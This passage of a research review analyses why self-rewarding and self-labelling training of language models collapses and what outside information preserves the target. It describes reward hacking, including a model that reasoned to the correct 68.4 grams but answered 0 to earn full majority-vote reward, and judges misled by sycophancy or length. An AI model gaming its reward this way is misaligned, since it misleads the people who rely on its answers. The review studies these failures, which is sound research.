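He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or exceeded training on the correct answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples for five kinds of self-generated reward, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

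The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, since each additional token lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per token led to repetition. Majority voting degraded more slowly, but it can produce a policy that ignores the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a Qwen2.5-3B model that learned to answer 0 to science problems. On one problem, its reasoning reached the correct answer, 68.4 grams, but it gave 0 as its final answer. Every sample agreed on 0, so the response earned the full reward.

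*Co-rewarding* (2025) also found that three Qwen models declined sharply under majority voting, while a method that uses votes on rephrased versions of each question stayed stable. Like the distorted recordings in speech recognition, rephrasing adds an assumption, here that the answer stays the same when the wording changes.

He and colleagues also trained the model on one problem at a time, using 25 problems and a reward based on the model's own confidence. In 22 of the 25 runs, training made the model more certain of its answer but didn't change whether the answer was right. In the other three, the answer changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

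Training on a wrong answer could still correct the model's answer to a different problem. The researchers trained separate copies of the model on six problems for which the highest-reward response was usually wrong. The answers to two problems outside the training data changed from wrong to right. The same two had also changed from wrong to right in the single-problem runs, where the model's most confident responses were usually correct. Greater confidence can therefore spread from one problem to another, and it helps where the model's most confident responses are already usually correct.

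### Why larger training sets collapse

Over 600 training steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but consistently saw it with 512 or more. They suggest that training on a small dataset changes the model's behaviour only on those problems, while training on a large one changes its behaviour in general.

The analysis of shared parameters by Ding offers a more precise explanation. In his model, every problem has two possible answers, and the policy gives the first with probability $p$. With three samples per problem, the average push on the log-odds of the first answer is proportional to

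$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This push favours whichever answer is already ahead. Suppose a parameter shared by all problems shifts slightly towards the first answer. On problems where $p$ is between 21% and 79%, the shift strengthens pushes towards the first answer and weakens pushes towards the other. The pushes no longer cancel, so the parameter moves further in the same direction. Problems outside this range dampen the shift instead.

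Because each problem's own parameters receive only $1/N$ of the training signal, the policy takes longer to become confident on each problem when there are many of them, and the shared bias has more time to grow. Collapse begins at roughly

$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln(F^*/F_0)},$$

where $\delta$ is the initial size of the shared bias, $\lambda$ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, $F_0$ is the initial push on each problem and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, about 0.096. In simulations with $\lambda = 0.1$ and an initial probability of 62% for each favoured answer, the critical number was 536. The favoured answer was right on 80% of problems at the start. Below the critical number, accuracy stayed near 80%. Above it, the policy gave the same answer to every problem and accuracy fell to 50%, while the majority-vote reward approached its maximum.

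Ding also trained a small neural network to judge which of two groups of digits has the larger sum. When he designed the network so that no parameter could push all answers the same way, it never collapsed. When he restored such a parameter, the collapse returned. Rewarding the network for giving the two answers equally often prevented the single-answer collapse, but accuracy still fell to chance because the answers came to follow a different shared pattern, unrelated to the task.

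The theory was less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. In one setup, 17 of 42 runs collapsed even though almost no problems were in the unstable range at the start. Ding did not test pretrained language models, so it is still unknown whether this mechanism produced the threshold between 128 and 512 problems.

### When wrong votes still help

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a gain from self-labelled training reported in *TTRL*, where the accuracy of a 64-sample majority vote on a mathematics benchmark rose from 66.4% to 85.2%. Training must have changed the majority answer on some problems, because only making the existing majorities more certain would have left this accuracy unchanged.

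Their explanation is that a model learns from many problems at once. In typical batches, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, so a wrong label has little effect unless other wrong labels push in the same direction. They measured the direction of the training update for five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. After they corrected for the random choice of problems, majority-vote labels and correct labels gave the same direction within the margin of error. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

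Random errors mostly slow training down. If each correct reward is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected update keeps its direction and its size is multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$, so 30% random errors leave 40% of the original step. But when Wilson and colleagues flipped the same share of rewards by a single rule, marking the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the errors added up across problems and destroyed the update's original direction.

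This account is compatible with later collapse. Wilson and colleagues compared updates at individual checkpoints, and training on correct answers still ended with higher majority accuracy than training on self-generated labels. They expect self-generated labels to fail on widely held misconceptions, and when repeated training on the same problems lets labelling errors accumulate.

Optimists can also point to training on small datasets, which protected a model's other abilities but didn't correct its mistakes on the training problems. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was wrong, and its performance on two competition benchmarks still improved. On the training problems, however, its majority answers were consistently wrong after 100 steps, even as it became more certain of them.

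### Preferences without an answer key

A collapse would be harder to notice when training on preferences than it was in the mathematics experiments. There, the self-generated reward rose whether accuracy improved or fell, and only the hidden answers showed which had happened. He et al. propose using the time until collapse to predict how well a model will respond to training with correct answers. They say this measure needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and reward accuracy can't be calculated without them.

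The argument that errors cancel is also weaker for preferences. A judge that favours long or familiar text does so on many prompts, so its mistakes are more like the common rule in Wilson and colleagues' experiment than like random flips. Wilson and colleagues also found that updates based on a learned reward model's scores differed measurably in direction from updates based on correct answers. A bias towards long text could explain why responses grew so much longer in the loops of Yuan and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, though people may have preferred some of the extra detail.

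Self-labelled training can give the wrong result even when the judge is unbiased, because a preference question, unlike a mathematics problem, may not have one right answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and a judge model picks A exactly 60% of the time. If the developer rewards the judge for agreeing with its own majority verdict, three exact updates with $\beta = 1$ raise its probability of picking A to 97%. This is harmless if the target is the majority's choice. But if the target is the distribution of preferences, the judge was correct before training and every update makes it less accurate.

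## What outside information would make the target recoverable?

A judge that matches people's 60–40 split before training and ends up at 97% has lost information about people. Information theory limits how much information about people a self-labelling loop could gain. The limit uses mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $Z$ reduces, on average, uncertainty about $X$.

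### The limit on a closed loop

Let $X$ be the target, such as the preferences of a human population, and let $Z_t$ be the model's parameters at the start of round $t$. In a closed loop, the model generates and labels data using only $Z_t$ and random noise unrelated to $X$, and training on these data produces $Z_{t+1}$. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, analyse this loop assuming that the new model depends only on the generated data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, also let the update start from the old parameters, as in fine-tuning.

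The derivation expands the information that both sets of parameters contain about $X$ in two ways:

$$I(X;Z_t,Z_{t+1}) = I(X;Z_t) + I(X;Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t) = I(X;Z_{t+1}) + I(X;Z_t\mid Z_{t+1}).$$

Once we know $Z_t$, the new parameters depend only on noise, so $I(X;Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)$ is zero. The last term can't be negative, which gives

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) = I(X;Z_t) - I(X;Z_t\mid Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t).$$

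This is the data processing inequality. The subtracted term is the information that the round destroys. If an external signal $S$ also influences training, the limit becomes

$$I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t) + I(X;S\mid Z_t),$$

where the extra term is what $S$ reveals about the target beyond what the model's parameters already reveal.

For example, suppose that 60% of people prefer one of two responses, A and B, and that each is equally likely to be the more popular one. If a model's parameters reveal only a favourite response, and that favourite is the popular one 80% of the time, the parameters contain 0.28 bits about which response is more popular. Another round of self-labelling adds no information. A label from one randomly chosen person adds only about 0.02 bits, but the information accumulates as more people provide labels.

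Many real loops are partly open. Yuan and colleagues, for instance, used human-filtered grading examples and let Claude 2 influence when training stopped. Li, Sun and Deng also count a judge as external if it stays fixed while the policy changes. That definition is too broad when the judge is a frozen copy of the initial model, because every later model then still depends only on the initial parameters and noise, and so can't contain more information about people than the initial model did. A frozen copy can keep the loop from losing information, which may be why fixing the judge helped so much in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. But to gain information about people, the loop needs a judge that learned something about them from other data.

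### Making existing information usable

The inequality allows a closed loop to keep all its information, so it doesn't imply collapse, which Li, Sun and Deng describe as the predicted outcome. A model can also perform better without gaining information. For example, training could take a model that gives the right answer 60% of the time and make it give that answer every time.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, similarly distinguish between how much information is available, which the inequality limits, and how much of it a system with limited time and memory can use. For instance, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can take an enormous amount of computation. Zenil et al. also argue that a loop needs an independent criterion for deciding which changes are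 improvements.

*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) gives a small example from geometry. A linear classifier given the raw inputs scored 0.37 at recognizing relations between geometric constraints, where chance is 0.125 and 1 is perfect. Linear classifiers using the internal activations of eight pretrained language models scored between 0.68 and 0.72. The activations can't contain more information about a particular input than the input does, and a more flexible classifier scored about 0.70 on the raw inputs. Pretraining had therefore put the information into a form that a linear classifier could use.

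Pretraining on human text also gives a model a lot of evidence about what people like, so even a closed loop starts with some information about the target. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens reasoning patterns that the base model already contains. It could similarly strengthen preferences that the model learned in pretraining.

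This kind of improvement may not last. Wang, Li and colleagues ran six self-training methods on a 4-billion-parameter model for 15 rounds, and in each case accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. In the run they examined most closely, accuracy fell from 43.0% in round 4 to 28.9% in round 15. The average number of different correct solutions among eight samples fell from 2.6 to 1.4. But according to their appendix, they checked answers in this run against the true ones. The run therefore wasn't closed, so its decline is poor evidence for the inequality.

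Adding outside mathematics questions also raised average accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, even though the model still wrote and checked the solutions itself. Outside prompts can therefore help even without outside answers. For preference training, prompts from real users would add information about what people ask, but much less about which responses they prefer.

### Eliciting preferences without labels

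The strongest evidence that models contain usable knowledge of human preferences comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels $y_i$ on examples $x_i$ that scores highly on

$$\alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions}.$$

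The first part is high when the pretrained model can predict each label from the others. On its own, it could reward useless solutions, such as giving every example the same label, so the second part penalizes contradictions, such as ranking A above B and also B above A. The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It always keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps others, especially early on.

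On questions about common misconceptions and school mathematics, models fine-tuned on these labels matched models trained on correct labels. On Alpaca, a dataset of paired responses, they did better than models trained on human preference labels. The human training labels came from one person per pair, while the test used the majority vote of four people, so the method may have predicted majority opinion better than a single rater does.

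Wen and colleagues also used a pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model to label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on them, and used that reward model to train an assistant. A separate reward model scored this assistant about the same on average as one trained with production-quality human labels, but higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding.

Coherence alone can't explain why the method finds the labels that people endorse. If we reverse every label in a coherent set, the new set has no contradictions either, and a model that has seen enough reversed examples could learn to predict the rest. The wording of the task probably determines which set the method finds. Each Alpaca example contains the claim that one response "is more helpful and harmless" than the other, and the model has learned from human text how people use those words. A short task description can therefore select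 one of many coherent sets of labels, but only if the model already associates the description with the right concept.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated this limit with pairs of poems in which the preferred poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. When the model had to judge which poem was better, the method did no better than chance. Preferring poems that mention the sun is coherent, but nothing in the task description indicated that preference.

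A description may fail even when it names the right concept. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods on more difficult datasets and found none reliable. Their full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), reports that most methods label examples by whichever feature is most prominent to the model, regardless of the concept specified in the prompt. When the researchers added a feature related to sycophancy (agreement with the user) to mathematics problems, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding a punctuation feature usually changed it by less than 5 points. On a set of online comments, almost every method's labels matched toxicity at least about as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt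 specified explicitness. Sycophancy is a particular concern for preference labels because a judge could easily mistake a flattering response for a good one.

Wen and colleagues' method also isn't designed to recover disagreement. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and nothing in the examples shows who is choosing. If the labels reproduced this split at random, the best possible average log-probability per label would be −0.67. If the labels always favoured the short answer, the average could be close to zero. The search would therefore favour labels that make everyone seem to agree.

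### A small sample of human labels

Human labels are a more direct check. Suppose a judge prefers model A's answer to model B's on 60% of a very large set of prompts. A developer collects one human label on each of 400 randomly chosen prompts, and people prefer A on 267 of them. The judge disagrees with the human label on 80 prompts, an error rate of 20%, and is equally accurate whichever answer people prefer.

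If the developer assumes that the two kinds of error are equally common on the full set, the earlier correction formula gives a true share of (0.60 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.40), or 66.7%. The error rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 24%. Over that interval, the formula gives a true share between 65% and 69%, a much narrower range than the earlier 60% to 100%.

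Much of this precision comes from the assumption about the errors:

| Estimate of the share preferring A | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.4 points |
| Judge's share, corrected with one error rate | 1.1 points |
| Judge's share, corrected with separate sensitivity and specificity | 3.3 points |
| Human share, adjusted using the judge's labels | 1.9 points |

Estimating the two error rates separately gives a less precise answer than ignoring the judge. The last method instead starts with the human share in the sample and adjusts it if the judge preferred A more or less often in the sample than in the full set. It doesn't assume equal error rates, and it makes the 400 human labels about as informative as 600 would be without the judge.

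A sample like this identifies the judge's average error rates for one set of prompts and one pair of models. Fiedler's results show that these rates can change with the model that wrote the answers, so a developer would need new human labels as the policy changes. The sample also reproduces the raters' mistakes. To learn how preferences differ between people, the developer needs richer records, such as answers to repeated questions, abstentions, longer rankings or linked answers from the same rater.

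### Reference data

Another way to bring in outside information is to mix a fixed set of responses into the training data every round. Zhao and colleagues include this in their analysis of loops with raters who disagree. If a share $\alpha$ of the data comes from a reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, and the rest comes from responses selected among many candidates, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_t(y)\,\frac{Q(y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[Q]},$$

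where $Q(y)$ is again the average exponentiated utility of a response. Setting $\pi_{t+1}$ equal to $\pi_t$ gives the fixed point

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-(1-\alpha)\,Q(y)/c},$$

where $c$ is the average of $Q$ under $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference data contain 60% A and 40% B, which is exactly the mix that people want, but the judge's multiplier is 1 for A and 2 for B:

| Share of reference data | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
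|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final probability of B | 100% | 88.5% | 55.8% | 41.9% | 40% |

Reference data stop the policy from collapsing onto one response. In this example, each positive share of reference data leads to one limit, whatever the starting policy, as long as that policy includes both responses. However, the limit matches the human mix only if the judge is indifferent between A and B or the loop uses no selected data. A developer who sees the policy settle at 55.8% B, and knows the reference mix and its share, could work backwards to the judge's multipliers, but these would reveal the judge's preferences rather than people's.

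Human labels have a different effect when they correct the judge. In the earlier example with 10% human labels, the judge's win rate converged to the human rate because the judge's own labels only preserved its current rate. Here, selection pushes the policy towards B in every round, and the reference data only partly counteract that push.

With a finite number $K$ of candidates, the convergence proof requires the share of reference data to exceed $(K-1)/K$, which is half for two candidates and three-quarters for four. The source of the data also matters. If the reference distribution is the initial policy, the limit still depends on that policy. If it is ordinary human writing, it reflects how often people write each kind of response, which may differ from how often they would like to receive it.

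### Automatic checks and written principles

An automatic check, such as a mathematical proof checker or a test suite for code, can supply an external signal very efficiently. Li, Sun and Deng attribute this efficiency to the fact that the check does not make some distinctions. Suppose a problem has eight acceptable solutions. A check that only separates acceptable from unacceptable responses gives at most one bit per response. Training on one reference solution also requires the model to learn which of the eight to reproduce, which can take up to three more bits. They call this extra information irrelevant to the task.

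When the goal is to learn preferences, those three bits may be the target. People may find one proof much clearer than another or prefer readable code to clever code, and a correctness check can't show which solution they would choose. ReST-EM has the same limitation. Li, Sun and Deng also note that reliable checks are hard to build for open-ended writing, creative work and subtle safety judgments, where developers most often rely on preferences.

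Written principles can cover these tasks. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, people choose the principles and a language model applies them to responses. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the designers' choice of principles encodes some of their preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the resulting preferences come from whatever does the labelling rather than from a sample of people.

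Suppose, in Fishburn's example, that accuracy always comes before tone. With two accurate responses and two inaccurate ones, this principle cuts the possible rankings from 24 to four. But these are the four rankings in Fishburn's two populations, so even choices from every menu can't determine how common each one is. A second principle that favours formal answers would leave a single ranking, but only because its author decided the question that people disagree about.

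Principles also need interpretation. A judge applying "Avoid unnecessary length" must still decide whether a worked example is necessary. Random differences in interpretation may do little harm. Li, Sun and Deng had a judge score 1,000 responses against written criteria 16 times each. For only 24% of the responses did its verdicts on every criterion stay the same all 16 times. Training with this judge still worked well, which they attribute to random errors cancelling out.

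Consistent errors are worse. In another of their projects, they trained a judge on correct answers from one model family and incorrect answers from another. The correct answers were usually longer, so the judge learned to recognize length and style instead of correctness. Balancing the sources fixed the problem. They also trained a judge repeatedly on its own verdicts, without any written criteria, and it became steadily stricter until it rejected nearly everything, even though the responses stayed the same.

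A developer could instead start from human choices. In Inverse Constitutional AI, a language model extracts principles from human annotations. This bases the principles on human judgments, but it can't recover distinctions that the annotations don't contain.

### When models train on each other's outputs

Human curation can move a model away from its own users' preferences when the model also trains on another model's outputs. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) trained two image generators on a mixture of real and generated images. The first model's simulated users preferred warm colours, and the second's preferred cool colours. Increasing the share of user-selected images in the first model's training data from 50% to 60% raised its score with its own users when at most 30% of its generated data came from the second model. When a larger share came from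 the second model, the score fell because more of the added images had the wrong colours.

They also give a theoretical example in which selection that initially points in the right direction lowers the final score. But repeated training in that example wouldn't reach the final state they calculate, because each full exchange between the models multiplies one kind of deviation from that state by about 1.6.

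The effect can occur even in a loop that converges. Suppose users want warmth, and selecting their favourite captions raises a text model's warmth by 1 but lowers its detail by 2. An image model is trained on these captions, and the warmth of its images falls by 0.8 for each unit of lost detail. The text model then learns from those images, so its final change in warmth is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6. The users' choices show that they like warmth, but the model's final behaviour suggests that they dislike it.

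### When people's preferences change

In the examples so far, people's preferences stay fixed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let them drift towards whatever the model produces. A vector $w_t$ describes how much users like each feature, such as a tone or a topic, and after each round it becomes

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,(\text{average features of the model's outputs}).$$

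Without reference data, every possible response has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that response and users have come to prefer its features. If no other response has the same features, the model will converge to that equilibrium whenever the response starts with a large enough advantage.

In a test on CIFAR-10 images, simulated users who initially preferred airplanes led the generator to produce over 95% airplanes after 20 rounds, while those who initially preferred cats led it towards cats. This is a weak test of changing preferences because, with $\beta = 0.01$, at least 82% of the weight was still on the initial preference after 20 rounds, so a fixed preference would have produced much the same result. Wei and colleagues report that other values of $\beta$ mainly changed how fast preferences moved.

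When 90% of the training data were real images spread evenly across the ten classes, both runs stayed close to an even mix. Wei and colleagues prove that with enough reference data, every starting point leads to the same equilibrium. If a utility gap of 1 changes the log-odds of a choice by 1, their sufficient condition requires generated data to make up less than 0.3% of the total. For the much more decisive users in the experiment, the limit is less than one part in ten billion. The runs were therefore stable with far more generated data, 10% of the total, than the theorem covers.

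They also used reference data to steer the outcome. To keep each of four image classes above 8%, they chose a reference mix that favoured those classes. All four stayed above the threshold after 20 rounds, with only a third of the data coming from the reference set. An even mix that made up half of the data did not keep all four above 8%. The method gives developers more control over the result, but the researchers chose the 8% threshold themselves, so it is not evidence of what users wanted.

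Changing preferences also make it harder to say what a developer should recover. At each single-response equilibrium, users are satisfied with the model, and new comparisons would show that it matches their preferences. If the loop had started slightly differently and ended with another response, the model would also match users' preferences. New labels from regular users identify their current preferences, which the model has helped to form. To learn what people preferred before the loop began, a developer needs labels from that time or from people who have had little contact with the model.
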